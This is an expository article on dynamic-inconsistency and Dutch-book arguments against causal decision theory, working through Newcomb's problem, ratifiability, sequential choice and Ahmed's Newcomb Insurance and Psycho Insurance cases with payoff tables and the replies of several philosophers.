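# Dynamic inconsistency and Dutch-book arguments against causal decision theory

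## Causal decision theory, predictors and choices made in sequence

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know everything that bears on the outcome. The standard answer is that she should maximise expected utility, which is the average of how good an act would be in each way the world might be, weighted by how likely each way is. Causal decision theory (CDT) is a version of this answer on which she should choose the act with the best expected effects, so a fact she cannot influence has the same probability whichever act she is considering. On its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act she would be gladdest to learn she had performed, counting what the act indicates as well as what it causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT is the prevailing view among theorists who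 distinguish the two.

For most everyday choices the two theories agree. They differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. The clearest such cases involve a predictor who has forecast the agent's choice with known reliability and arranged the payoffs before the agent chooses. Critics of CDT have used predictors to construct two kinds of argument about an agent who follows CDT at every step in a series of choices. In dynamic-inconsistency arguments, she abandons a plan she has just adopted. In Dutch-book arguments, she ends up with less money than she could have had, whatever the state of the world.

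### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the original predictor case in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Suppose he is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and the agent knows all this.

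| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let A be an act and K a state, meaning a description of everything relevant that the agent cannot influence. Here the state is what the predictor expected, and so what the opaque box holds. P stands for the agent's probabilities, and D(A & K) for how much she values doing A in state K, which in this case is just the number of dollars. Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished two quantities in 1978, and Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, gives convenient formulas for both. With the sums running over all the states, they are:

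V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · D(A & K)

U(A) = Σ P(K) · D(A & K)

V is news value, the quantity that evidential decision theorists maximise. To work it out, the agent supposes that she has learned she is doing A and lets that news shift her opinion about the state. If she takes one box, the predictor very probably expected it:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

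U is causal expected utility. Here the agent uses her present, unconditional probabilities for the states, and she uses the same ones for every act. If p is her probability that the million is in the box, then:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out ahead by $1,000 regardless of p. Spencer and Wells prove the same result in *Why Take Both Boxes?* for an agent with any beliefs.

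A causalist can treat her own conduct as evidence. If she is 99% sure that she will take one box, she should think it about 98% likely that the million is there, and value taking one box at roughly $980,000 and taking both at roughly $981,000. If she is equally sure that she will take both, she should put the chance of the million at about 2%, and the values fall to roughly $20,000 and $21,000. CDT does not allow her to use one set of probabilities for one act on the menu and a different set for another. Once she has acted, she updates on her act by conditionalisation, as she would on any other fact, adopting the probabilities she previously held conditional on what she has now learned. If she faces a further choice involving the same predictor, the weights in U may therefore have changed since the last one. Several of the sequential arguments against CDT depend on such changes.

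Many two-boxers appeal to causal dominance so that their case doesn't rest on an expected-utility formula that one-boxers reject. One option causally dominates another if it does better in every one of a set of states that the agent knows she cannot influence. Spencer and Wells show why the states must be beyond her influence with the example of an extortionist who will smash a driver's windscreen unless she pays him $10. Whether the windscreen ends up broken or whole, she would be $10 better off not having paid, but refusing is plainly foolish because paying keeps it whole. In Newcomb's problem, nothing the agent does now can alter the contents of the opaque box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever it contains. Gallow illustrates this with a smaller version of the problem, in which one box always holds $10 more than the other and the agent is playing on behalf of an orphan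 who can see inside. She knows in advance that, whatever the boy sees, he will beg her to take the box with more money.

An agent who maximises U can never choose a causally dominated option. If an option is worse in every state, its average is worse too, whatever the weights. (Spencer and Wells accept two-boxing but deny that choosing a dominated option is always irrational, so on their view this is a defect in CDT.)

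### Ratifiable and unstable choices

In Newcomb's problem the causalist's verdict stays the same while she deliberates, but in other problems it changes. Gibbard and Harper's example is a man in Damascus who has an appointment with Death at midnight. He can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and he will live if Death goes to the other city. Death is excellent at predicting where he will be.

Suppose Death is right 99% of the time, and count survival as 100 and dying as 0. If the man becomes sure that he will stay, he should think it 99% likely that Death is waiting in Damascus, which makes U(stay) equal to 1 and U(go) equal to 99. So he resolves to go. But once he is sure that he will go, he should think it 99% likely that Death is in Aleppo, which reverses the two utilities. An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expected utility once the agent is sure she will choose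 it. Only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, and the man in Damascus has no ratifiable option. If a predictor instead puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he expects the agent to take, both options are ratifiable, because being sure that she will take either box makes that box the better choice.

Causalists disagree about how to advise the man in Damascus. If he keeps recalculating U and revising how likely he thinks he is to go, he will stop at 50%, where both options are worth 50. This is an equilibrium of deliberation, a state of decision or indecision that further deliberation gives him no reason to leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both hold that rational deliberation can end in such a state, though they disagree about whether the regret that follows counts against the act the man then performs. Arif Ahmed and Ralph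 Wedgwood object that deliberation ought to settle on an option. Alternatively, the man could let a coin toss decide, which is ratifiable if Death cannot foresee the result.

Although the case is unstable, it gives little reason to prefer evidential decision theory to CDT. Staying and going each have a news value of 1, so an evidential decision theorist can expect to die just as surely. To show that a causal decision theorist loses something by her instability, a critic has to give her more than one choice.

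### Plans and ways of choosing in sequence

Theorists represent a series of choices as a tree, with a branch for each act available at each choice point. A plan specifies one act for every choice point. An agent can treat the problem in normal form, as a single choice among plans, or in extensive form, as separate choices that she makes as she reaches them.

The traditional illustration is Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the sirens, whose song makes any sailor want to stay there for good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out three plans for him. He can have his crew tie him to the mast, which brings him home with some humiliation. He can sail unbound and stay with the sirens. Or he can sail unbound and carry on home, the outcome he most wants. In normal form, the last plan is best. But Ulysses knows that once he hears the singing, he will want to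 stay.

A myopic (or naive) chooser treats every path through the tree as open to him and takes the one that looks best at present. A myopic Ulysses sails unbound, intending to go home, and never leaves the Sirens' island. A sophisticated chooser works backward from the end of the tree. He predicts what he will do at the last choice point, rules out the branches he will not take, and then picks the best present act given what remains. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts that he would stay on the island if he sailed unbound, so he asks to be tied up.

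Resolute choice means carrying out an earlier plan because one adopted it, even if another act now looks better. Its defenders do not usually have Ulysses in mind, since the Sirens' song transforms his desires. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), is a purer test. A billionaire will pay an agent a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make her ill for a day. She does not have to drink it to be paid. By the afternoon the money is either in her account or not, so she gains nothing by drinking. But if she can see now that she will not drink, she can hardly form the intention. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that she should plan to drink the toxin and then drink it. They argue that rationality consists in following the procedure of deliberation that serves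 one best, and that an agent who reconsiders each act when the time comes will not get the million.

Many find that conclusion hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether it makes sense for an agent to choose against her own all-things-considered preferences. If she cares about sticking to her plans, the value she gives the outcomes should already reflect that. For this reason, most work on sequential choice assumes that rational agents are sophisticated, and causalists usually are. Drinking in the afternoon has no good effects, so a causalist won't drink, and she will know this the night before.

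An agent is dynamically consistent if the plans she may adopt agree with the acts she may perform when the time comes. Ulysses is not, but he has an excuse, since his desires change along the way. Gallow formulates a principle that excludes such cases by applying only when the agent is certain to keep her desires and her rationality and to learn nothing unexpected. Under those conditions, presenting the options in stages should not make a permissible choice impermissible. Suppose that an agent may permissibly order steak from a menu of chicken, steak and fish. If the waiter instead first asks whether she wants the fish, and will offer the other two only if she says no, then she may permissibly decline the fish. If CDT violates a principle of this kind, a change in desires cannot explain the violation.

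### Dutch books

To show that dynamic inconsistency is harmful, philosophers use Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee the agent a loss, even though she regards each one as acceptable. In a diachronic Dutch book, the bookmaker offers the bets at different times, and the agent regards each as acceptable when it is offered.

The best-known example is an argument for conditionalisation that David Lewis devised and Paul Teller first reported in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives it in general form, and simple numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose that a woman thinks rain tomorrow morning is 50% likely and that, if it rains, the afternoon's match is 80% likely to be off. She also plans, for no good reason, to lower that 80% to 60% if she sees rain. A bookmaker who knows her plan sells her three bets today:

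- $100 if it rains and the match is off, for $40
- $80 if it stays dry, for $40
- $20 if it rains, for $10

Each price is fair by her own probabilities, and she pays $90 in all. If the morning is dry, she collects $80 and has lost $10. If it rains, she collects $20 on the last bet, and the bookmaker then offers her $60 for a promise to pay him $100 if the match is off, which is also fair given her new probability of 60%. If the match is off, the $100 she owes cancels the $100 due to her from the first bet. She has then taken in $80 against the $90 she paid, so she again loses $10.

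The loss counts against her because she could have avoided it. If she had planned to stay at 80%, she would have asked $80 for that final promise and finished $10 ahead if it rained. A sure loss does not by itself show irrationality. A robber who takes $10 from everyone on a particular road inflicts a sure loss on each of them, but this is no objection to anyone's theory of choice. A person can also sensibly accept a small certain loss to avoid the risk of a large one. The criticism has to be that the agent ended up with less than she would have from another course available to her, and that only her own way of choosing kept her from taking it.

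Writers on Dutch books also disagree about how much the bookmaker may know. Christopher Hitchcock has suggested that a Dutch book counts against an agent only if the bookmaker can set it up without knowing anything the agent doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this condition on the ground that the defect lies in the agent's attitudes, whether or not anyone can exploit it. The question comes up again when the bookmaker is a predictor who knows what is in the boxes.

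A harder dispute concerns what it means for a course of action to be open. Sailing unbound and then going home consists of two acts. Ulysses could perform each when its moment came if he wanted to, but no decision he makes on the ship can make him perform the second. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that when a decision rule leads agents to disaster only because they cannot bind themselves to a plan, the disaster does not count against the rule. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham finds that this defence has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and recommends giving it up. Ahmed sides with the critics for a different reason. Two-boxers rely on the principle that people should not choose an act they know will leave them worse off than some identifiable alternative. Schwarz explains in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that Ahmed argues that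 whatever supports this principle for single acts supports its counterpart for sequences.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

A much older complaint is that causalists end up with less money. People who face Newcomb's problem with the 99% predictor get about $990,000 on average if they take one box and about $11,000 if they take both. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, reports that one-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart.

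The complaint is weak as a formal argument. The average returns are the news values V worked out above, so anyone who assumes that the rational act is the one with the highest average return has assumed EDT. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells suggests that the complaint is better read as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT get richer in Newcomb's problem, and the proposed explanation is that EDT's advice is better.

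Causalists answer that the one-boxers are richer because the predictor offered them more money. Most of them chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while most of the two-boxers chose between nothing and $1,000. Lewis said that "the riches were reserved for the irrational", and that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. Wells gives a parallel case in which the predictor is replaced by an observer who fills the opaque box only for people he judges to have blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen to favour one box and everyone else takes both, the one-boxers will again be far richer, but nobody would think them wiser, since each could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

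Wealth can still be a sign of good judgement when opportunities are equal. In another of Wells's cases, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and people can either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and those who pay lose $2,000. Everyone faces the same odds, so only their choices can explain the difference between these averages.

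With this reply, the causalist can explain her poverty without conceding a mistake, but she is unlikely to convert anyone. Her idea of a fair comparison holds fixed whatever the agent cannot influence, which an evidential decision theorist declines to do when choosing. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a dialogue in which the two-boxer, pressed to say which comparisons are fair, finds herself repeating familiar formulations of CDT. Lewis had already conceded something similar. He tried to raise the same objection against evidentialists by imagining a predictor who leaves a million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by their standard. He found that no such predictor is possible, because announcing a large enough reward for a choice raises its news value and so makes it rational by that standard. One-boxers can therefore consistently refuse to believe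 that a predictor could knowingly make the rational poor, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

Many causalists also grant that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem would do well to become a one-boxer before the predictor makes his forecast, since that would cause the million to be there. They add that once the forecast is made, taking both boxes is still the rational act. The theory thus already implies that the best disposition can differ from the best act, and causalists have mostly been comfortable with this.

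This standoff led critics to look for a more damaging case. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem takes all the money available to her, so she does badly only in comparison with people who were offered more. It would be more damaging if she did worse than she herself could have done, with the predictions and the contents of the boxes held fixed. She would then fail by the causalist's own standard, and the causalist could no longer reply that the offers were unequal.

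No single choice can produce a certain loss of this kind. If the agent can decline and keep what she has, declining causally dominates any offer that is sure to lose her money, so an agent who maximises U will decline. A guaranteed loss therefore requires at least two choices, as in Ahmed's cases involving insurance against one's own earlier bet, although one choice is enough for a loss on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe both kinds of case in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. In their Adversarial Offer, the causalist makes a single purchase from a predictor and loses money in expectation. They present an extension of this case as a diachronic Dutch book.

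## How a plan becomes unacceptable after its first step

Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), a book-length defence of EDT, contains a case of the kind these critics wanted, called Newcomb Insurance. The agent makes two choices, and if she follows CDT both times, she ends up with $50 less than she could have had, whatever the predictor did.

The agent first faces a simplified version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her to take both. After choosing, but before anyone looks inside, she must bet on whether his prediction was right. She can bet that it was right, which wins $25 or loses $75, or that it was wrong, which wins $75 or loses $25. She knows all this from the start and thinks the predictor is very reliable.

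Here is what each plan pays, adding the contents of the opaque box to the result of the bet:

| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accuracy | $100 + $25 = $125 | $0 − $75 = −$75 |
| One box, bet against | $100 − $25 = $75 | $0 + $75 = $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on accuracy | $100 − $75 = $25 | $0 + $25 = $25 |
| Two boxes, bet against | $100 + $75 = $175 | $0 − $25 = −$25 |

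The name "insurance" comes from the two middle rows, where the bet exactly offsets the uncertainty about the box. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, finds it odd that the transparent box is empty, since a causalist then has no reason to care about the first choice on its own. He also considers a version with money in that box, and the argument still works if the sum is less than $50.

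### Choosing among whole plans

Suppose first that the agent treats the problem in normal form, as a single choice among the four plans. Two of them causally dominate the other two:

- "Two boxes, bet against" beats "one box, bet on accuracy", paying $175 rather than $125 if the predictor expected one box, and −$25 rather than −$75 if he expected both.
- "One box, bet against" beats "two boxes, bet on accuracy", paying $75 rather than $25 in either case.

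The difference is always $50. Someone who takes one box and bets that the prediction was right is in effect betting that the predictor expected one box, and so is someone who takes two boxes and bets that the prediction was wrong. But the one-boxer risks $75 to win $25, while the two-boxer risks $25 to win $75.

An agent who maximises U over plans will therefore never choose one that ends with a bet on accuracy. Which of the other plans she prefers depends on q, her probability that the predictor expected one box:

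U(one box, bet against) = $75

U(two boxes, bet against) = q × $175 − (1 − q) × $25 = q × $200 − $25

Taking two boxes is better if q is above one half, and taking one is better if q is below it. Either way, the best plan ends with a bet against the predictor. (Whether she could really settle on such a plan is a further question, since becoming sure of either one makes the other look better.)

### After the first choice

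By the time she has to bet, the agent has already taken her box or boxes, and she has only the two bets to compare. Let p be her probability that the predictor was right about the choice she has just made. Then:

U(bet on accuracy) = p × $25 − (1 − p) × $75 = p × $100 − $75

U(bet against) = (1 − p) × $75 − p × $25 = $75 − p × $100

Both bets have an expected value of zero when p is 0.75. Above that, she should bet on accuracy. When p is 0.95, betting on accuracy is worth $20 and betting against it is worth −$20. These values are the same whether she took one box or two, and an evidential decision theorist would make the same bet.

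Suppose she starts out thinking it 70% likely that the predictor expected one box. "Two boxes, bet against" then has the highest causal expected utility, at 0.7 × $175 − 0.3 × $25 = $115. If she is a myopic chooser, she adopts this plan and takes both boxes. She then conditionalises on having taken both. Given that choice, it is 95% likely that the predictor expected two boxes, so her probability that he expected one drops from 70% to 5%. Completing the plan is now worth 0.05 × $175 − 0.95 × $25 = −$15, whereas a bet on accuracy will bring her total to $25 for certain. She abandons the plan, although her desires haven't changed, nobody has opened the box, and she has learned only that she took both boxes as planned.

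This version of the story is vulnerable because a reflective agent would not get as far as taking the boxes on those terms. Neal points out that as she becomes more set on taking both, she should become more confident that the predictor expected it, so the plan loses its appeal before she acts on it. He complains that Ahmed overlooks this instability in the myopic procedure. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, makes the more general point that in problems like this one, a plan can maximise causal expected utility only while the agent believes she won't choose it, so we should expect it to stop doing so once she begins to carry it out. A better test of CDT would use an agent who foresees this.

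### Working back from the bet

A sophisticated chooser knows that she will bet on accuracy whichever boxes she takes, so she sets aside both plans that end with a bet against the predictor. Her first choice is then between these:

U(one box) = q × $125 − (1 − q) × $75 = q × $200 − $75

U(two boxes) = $25

Taking one box is better if q is above one half, and taking two is better if q is below one half. Unlike in the standard Newcomb problem, what a causalist should do now depends on what she thinks the predictor expected.

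That in turn depends on what she thinks she will do. If r is her probability that she will take one box, then q = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r). With p at 0.95, this simplifies to q = 0.05 + 0.9 × r, so q is above one half exactly when r is. Taking one box is worth $115 to her if she is sure she will take one, and −$65 if she is sure she will take two. Taking two is worth $25 in both cases. Both options are ratifiable, and whichever one she leans toward at the outset, the calculation will make her lean further toward it. Neal wonders whether a thoughtful person would let a hunch formed before deliberation settle the matter.

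It doesn't matter to Ahmed's argument whether she takes one box or two. If she takes one box and bets on accuracy, "two boxes, bet against" would have paid her $50 more. If she takes two boxes and bets on accuracy, she gets $25 whatever was predicted, when "one box, bet against" would have given her $75 whatever was predicted. She can work out both sums in advance, which makes the two-boxer's position especially awkward. Permissive CDT allows either first choice, and best-equilibrium CDT allows only the one worth $115, so both versions let her complete a dominated plan. This is not yet a Dutch book, because she may only make less than she could have, without losing money.

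The reasoning assumes that she would bet on accuracy after either first choice, including one she is sure she won't make. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz questions this assumption when he discusses a similar case of Ahmed's. He considers someone facing the standard Newcomb's problem who is sure that she will take both boxes, and therefore sure that the opaque box is empty. If she took only the opaque box instead, she might think that it held a million dollars, or she might think that she was knowingly taking an empty box and that the predictor had made a mistake. Schwarz finds the second view defensible.

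In Newcomb Insurance, that answer would undo the sophisticated chooser's calculation. An agent who was sure of taking two boxes would expect that, if she took one, she would still think the predictor had expected two. She would then bet that he was wrong and collect $75 instead of $25, so taking two boxes would not be ratifiable. Taking one box would not be ratifiable either, by similar reasoning.

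Ahmed's assumption is safer if the agent is disposed to conditionalise on whatever she does. Even while she is sure she will take two boxes, she can be 95% confident that the predictor expected one box, conditional on her taking one, and she would adopt that confidence if she took one box after all. Schwarz's answer requires her to stop conditionalising in just the case she doesn't expect.

### The argument in full

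Two-boxers often say that a person who takes one box in Newcomb's problem could have done better. According to Neal, Ahmed's main aim is to disarm this complaint, by showing that a causalist can be open to it as well. His argument can be set out as follows, for a predictor whom the agent thinks more than 75% reliable:

1. An agent should not choose an act if she knows that it will leave her worse off than some identifiable alternative would have.
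2. Whatever justifies this principle for single acts also justifies it for sequences of acts.
3. So an agent should not make a sequence of choices if she knows in advance that it will leave her worse off than some identifiable alternative sequence would have.
4. Whichever first choice she makes in Newcomb Insurance, she will update on it by conditionalisation and remain confident that the predictor was right. CDT then requires her to bet on accuracy.
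5. CDT permits her to take one box or permits her to take two.
6. So CDT permits her, choosing step by step, to carry out "one box, bet on accuracy" or "two boxes, bet on accuracy".
7. She knows in advance that each of these sequences will leave her $50 worse off than an identifiable alternative.
8. So CDT permits a sequence that violates the principle in 3.

A causalist who keeps her theory must give up the principle for sequences. Ahmed argues that, by premise 2, she must then give it up for single acts too, which Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* quotes him as calling "completely unmotivated". She would then lose the simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

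The argument is therefore against a reason for believing CDT. Concluding that CDT is false would require accepting the principle for sequences as true. Ahmed cannot insist on that, since he acknowledges that an evidential decision theorist could also have done better in Newcomb Insurance, because she takes one box and bets on accuracy.

Causalists can resist in more than one way. Weirich (2015), in his review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, rejects premise 2, arguing that an agent controls each choice directly but the sequence only indirectly. Spencer and Wells can give up premise 1 because they derive two-boxing from a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value. Anyone who shares Schwarz's doubts about what the agent would believe after an unexpected first choice needs some defence of premise 5.

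Schwarz describes a stricter version of the case that even a causalist who rejects the principle for sequences has to explain. Suppose the agent is certain from the start that she will take both boxes. Taking them then teaches her nothing, and she has the same relevant beliefs and desires when she bets as she had before. So it seems not to matter whether she makes the two choices in turn or at once. But if she makes them at once, the plan with the highest causal expected utility includes a bet against the predictor, and if she makes them in turn, she should bet that the predictor was accurate.

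### Why the act counts as evidence only afterwards

In premise 4 the agent treats her first choice as evidence about the prediction, although she ignored this evidence when she evaluated her options. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed traces the problem to this combination, and he blames the view that someone who is still deciding whether to do something may ignore the evidence that doing it would provide, even when onlookers can see the connection.

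The causalist has a reasonable explanation for the difference. Fusco mentions in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that people who see a therapist are more likely than others to be anxious. This is no reason to stay away, since seeing a therapist doesn't make anyone anxious. But suppose a woman has decided to go and is in the waiting room when a friend offers her a bet on whether she will score highly on an anxiety test. She would be foolish to ignore where she is. When she was deciding whether to go, she needed to know what going would cause. To decide whether to take the bet, she needs to know how anxious she is, and her decision to see a therapist is evidence of that.

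In Newcomb Insurance, she can influence less at the second choice than at the first. She is 95% confident that the predictor is right both before and after she takes her boxes. Before she takes them, she can't affect what he predicted, but she can still affect whether he is right. If he predicted one box, taking one makes him right and taking two makes him wrong. So when she compares whole plans, she holds his prediction fixed and lets his accuracy vary with what she does. By the time she bets, his accuracy is also settled, and she can apply her 95% to it directly. This is why the mismatch persists in the version where she is certain of her first choice and learns nothing from it.

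So conditionalisation has a smaller part in the argument than the myopic agent's change of mind suggests. It ensures that an agent who was unsure what she would do is still confident in the predictor after she acts. Suppose instead that a causalist refuses to update on her own acts. If she began by thinking it 70% likely that the predictor expected one box, she still thinks so after taking both, and she values a bet against him at 0.7 × $75 − 0.3 × $25 = $45. She makes that bet and completes a plan that no other plan dominates.

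The agent's consistency has serious drawbacks. She accepts that the predictor was right about 95% of the people who took both boxes, and such people lose $20 on average when they bet against him. She would also be vulnerable to the diachronic Dutch book that Lewis devised against people who plan to depart from conditionalisation, with her own act in place of the morning's rain. Fusco observes that the usual updating rule appears to apply to an agent's own acts as it does to everything else she learns.

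A more practical worry is that the predictor may not be reliable enough for the argument. Ahmed stipulates that the predictor "neither knows nor cares" about the bet. Neal replies that a predictor who works from records of past choices would need records of people who knew a bet was coming, since this knowledge is bound to affect how many boxes some of them take. A good track record in ordinary Newcomb problems would not justify a value of p above 0.75 here. Ahmed can stipulate a good track record with people who knew about the bet, although Neal doubts that people who waver between plans would be so predictable.

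### Anticipating what one will learn

An agent who knows how she will revise her opinions after each act could use those revised opinions when she chooses. Andy Egan defended a policy of this kind in 2007, for reasons unrelated to sequences of choices. In his example, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator, and she wants to shoot only if she will hit him. A brain lesion makes people murderous and spoils their aim. Mary now doubts that she will shoot, so she doubts that she has the lesion and trusts her aim. If she learned that she was shooting, she would expect to miss. Egan thinks that she should not shoot, and that she should base her choice on the opinion she would have about her aim if she shot.

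Egan meant this to be an alternative to EDT as well as to standard CDT, and he agreed with causalists about Newcomb's problem. Fusco argues that on the leading accounts of the conditionals involved, the proposal turns into EDT. Write A □→ K for "if she were to do A, K would obtain". In the version of CDT that Gibbard and Harper developed, the weight that K receives in evaluating A is the probability of this conditional, P(A □→ K). When K is something the agent can't influence, such as a past prediction, this is simply P(K). Egan's proposal replaces it with the probability she would give the conditional on learning that she had done A. By the definition of conditional probability:

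P(A □→ K | A) = P((A □→ K) & A) / P(A)

Now suppose that she does A. Then the conditional "if she were to do A, K would obtain" is true just when K does obtain. The numerator is therefore the same as P(K & A), which gives:

P(A □→ K | A) = P(K & A) / P(A) = P(K | A)

This is the weight used in calculating news value. An agent who follows the policy with every act will always agree with EDT.

Gibbard and Harper had already proved this in 1978, on the assumption that for any act and any outcome, either the outcome would follow or it would not. Lewis rejected that assumption because of cases involving chance. If nobody tosses a fair coin, it is odd to insist either that it would have landed heads or that it would have landed tails. Fusco shows that the collapse recurs in Lewis's version of CDT, where the conditionals concern what the chances would be.

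In Newcomb Insurance with p at 0.95, the policy gives the four plans values of $115, $75, $25 and −$15, in the order of the table. "One box, bet on accuracy" is now the best plan, and the agent will still want to bet on accuracy once she has taken one box, so her acts match her plan. But she has achieved this by adopting the news values, and in the standard Newcomb's problem she would now take one box. A causalist therefore can't remove the mismatch in this way and remain a causalist. The policy also fails to satisfy the principle for sequences, since "two boxes, bet against" would still have paid $50 more.

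The agent doesn't seem to waste information by declining to anticipate, because her current opinion already allows for what she will learn. Suppose she thinks it 70% likely that the predictor expected one box. By the formula above, she should then think it about 72% likely that she will take one. She therefore expects a 72% chance of ending up 95% confident that he expected one box and a 28% chance of ending up 5% confident, which average to her present 70%. Egan's policy would have her use a different future opinion for each option, so that taking one box gets credit for the prediction that usually goes with it. Causalists rejected that in Newcomb's problem, and one reply Fusco offers them is that the argument from anticipation makes the same appeal in another form.

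Fusco favours a different reply, which she only sketches. Some statements seem impossible to learn by conditionalising. For example, if a man who has ruled out rain comes to accept that it might rain, he should give rain some probability, but conditionalising can never raise a probability from zero. Fusco suggests that claims about the chances an act would produce also need their own rule. Under this rule, an agent who performs an act should match her opinions to the chances she expected it to produce, even when conditionalising would give a different result.

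Fusco offers this rule as an answer to Egan, but it would also defeat premise 4 if it covered past events. Taking both boxes doesn't change the chance that the predictor expected one-boxing, so an agent who put that chance at 70% would leave it there and bet against him. She would again be ignoring the predictor's 95% record with people who made the same choice. A causalist who wants to bet sensibly once she has chosen would do better to contest the premise that extends dominance from single acts to sequences.

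## From reversal to certain loss

In Newcomb Insurance, the causalist ends up with $50 less than she could have had, but she may still make money overall. In Psycho Insurance, a case from the last chapter of Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, she can lose money whatever the predictor did. Ahmed calls this case a diachronic Dutch book against CDT.

### Psycho Insurance

The agent has a button in front of her, and leaving it alone costs nothing. If she presses it, she loses $1 if a reliable predictor expected her to press and gains $1 if he expected her not to. After she has pressed or not, but before she learns the result, a bookmaker offers her a bet that the predictor was right. She wins $0.50 if he was and loses $1.50 if he wasn't. She knows all of this from the start. Schwarz sets out what the four plans pay:

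| Plan | Predictor expected her to press | Predictor expected her not to press |
|---|---|---|
| Press, accept the bet | −$1 + $0.50 = −$0.50 | $1 − $1.50 = −$0.50 |
| Press, refuse the bet | −$1 | $1 |
| Don't press, accept the bet | $0 − $1.50 = −$1.50 | $0 + $0.50 = $0.50 |
| Don't press, refuse the bet | $0 | $0 |

If she presses and then bets, she loses $0.50 in both states. If she does neither, she keeps her money.

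A sophisticated chooser considers the bet first. As in Newcomb Insurance, she stands to lose three times what she could win, so she should accept if she is more than 75% sure that the predictor was right. She expects to be that sure whether or not she presses.

Now let x be her probability that the predictor expected her to press:

U(press) = −$0.50

U(don't press) = (1 − x) × $0.50 − x × $1.50 = $0.50 − x × $2

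Pressing is better whenever x is above one half. If x is 0.7, for example, leaving the button alone is worth −$0.90, so she presses, accepts the bet and loses $0.50.

Without the bet, she would want to press only if x were below one half. The bet reverses this because she knows that she will soon stake $1.50 on the predictor being right. If he expected her to press, leaving the button alone would make him wrong and lose her the stake, so she presses to protect the bet. With x at 0.7, the best of the four plans is to refuse both offers, and she would much prefer to do that. But she knows that she will want the bet once she has dealt with the button, so she can't count on refusing it. Of the two plans she can expect to complete, the one with the certain loss looks less bad.

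The causalist makes the same kind of choice here as in Newcomb Insurance. Subtracting $75 from every payoff in that case and dividing by 100 gives the table above, with pressing in place of taking both boxes. In both cases she accepts a certain sum when another plan would have brought her a larger one. Ahmed has set the larger sum at zero here, so the certain sum is a loss. A good excuse for the first case therefore also works for the second. But somebody else can now profit from her. As Oesterheld and Conitzer observe, people have an incentive to put a causalist in a situation where she will voluntarily hand over money, which makes such cases harder to dismiss as unlikely to arise.

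The loss depends on her beliefs about the prediction. If x is below one half, she leaves the button alone, accepts the bet and will probably win $0.50. Her plan is still causally dominated, since pressing the button and refusing the bet would have paid $0.50 more in either state, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. Schwarz also points out that Ahmed doesn't specify whether x is her probability before or after she deliberates, and argues that under best-equilibrium CDT x could not remain above one half.

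### Ahmed's Insurance

In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer describes a variant he calls Ahmed's Insurance, which works even against an agent who thinks the two predictions equally likely. A transparent box holds $10. An opaque box holds $50 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a $50 debt she must repay if he expected her to take both. As in Newcomb Insurance, she can bet $75 to win $25 that the predictor was right, or $25 to win $75 that he was wrong.

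| Plan | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accuracy | $50 + $25 = $75 | −$50 − $75 = −$125 |
| One box, bet against | $50 − $25 = $25 | −$50 + $75 = $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on accuracy | $60 − $75 = −$15 | −$40 + $25 = −$15 |
| Two boxes, bet against | $60 + $75 = $135 | −$40 − $25 = −$65 |

The second plan guarantees a gain of $25, and the third guarantees a loss of $15. As before, an agent who thinks the predictor more than 75% reliable will bet on his accuracy whichever boxes she takes. If c is her probability that the opaque box holds the debt, her first choice is between:

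U(one box) = (1 − c) × $75 − c × $125 = $75 − c × $200

U(two boxes) = −$15

Taking two boxes is better when $75 − c × $200 is less than −$15, which is when c is above 0.45. If c is 0.5, taking one box is worth −$25, so she takes both boxes, bets on accuracy and loses $15, although she could have been certain of gaining $25.

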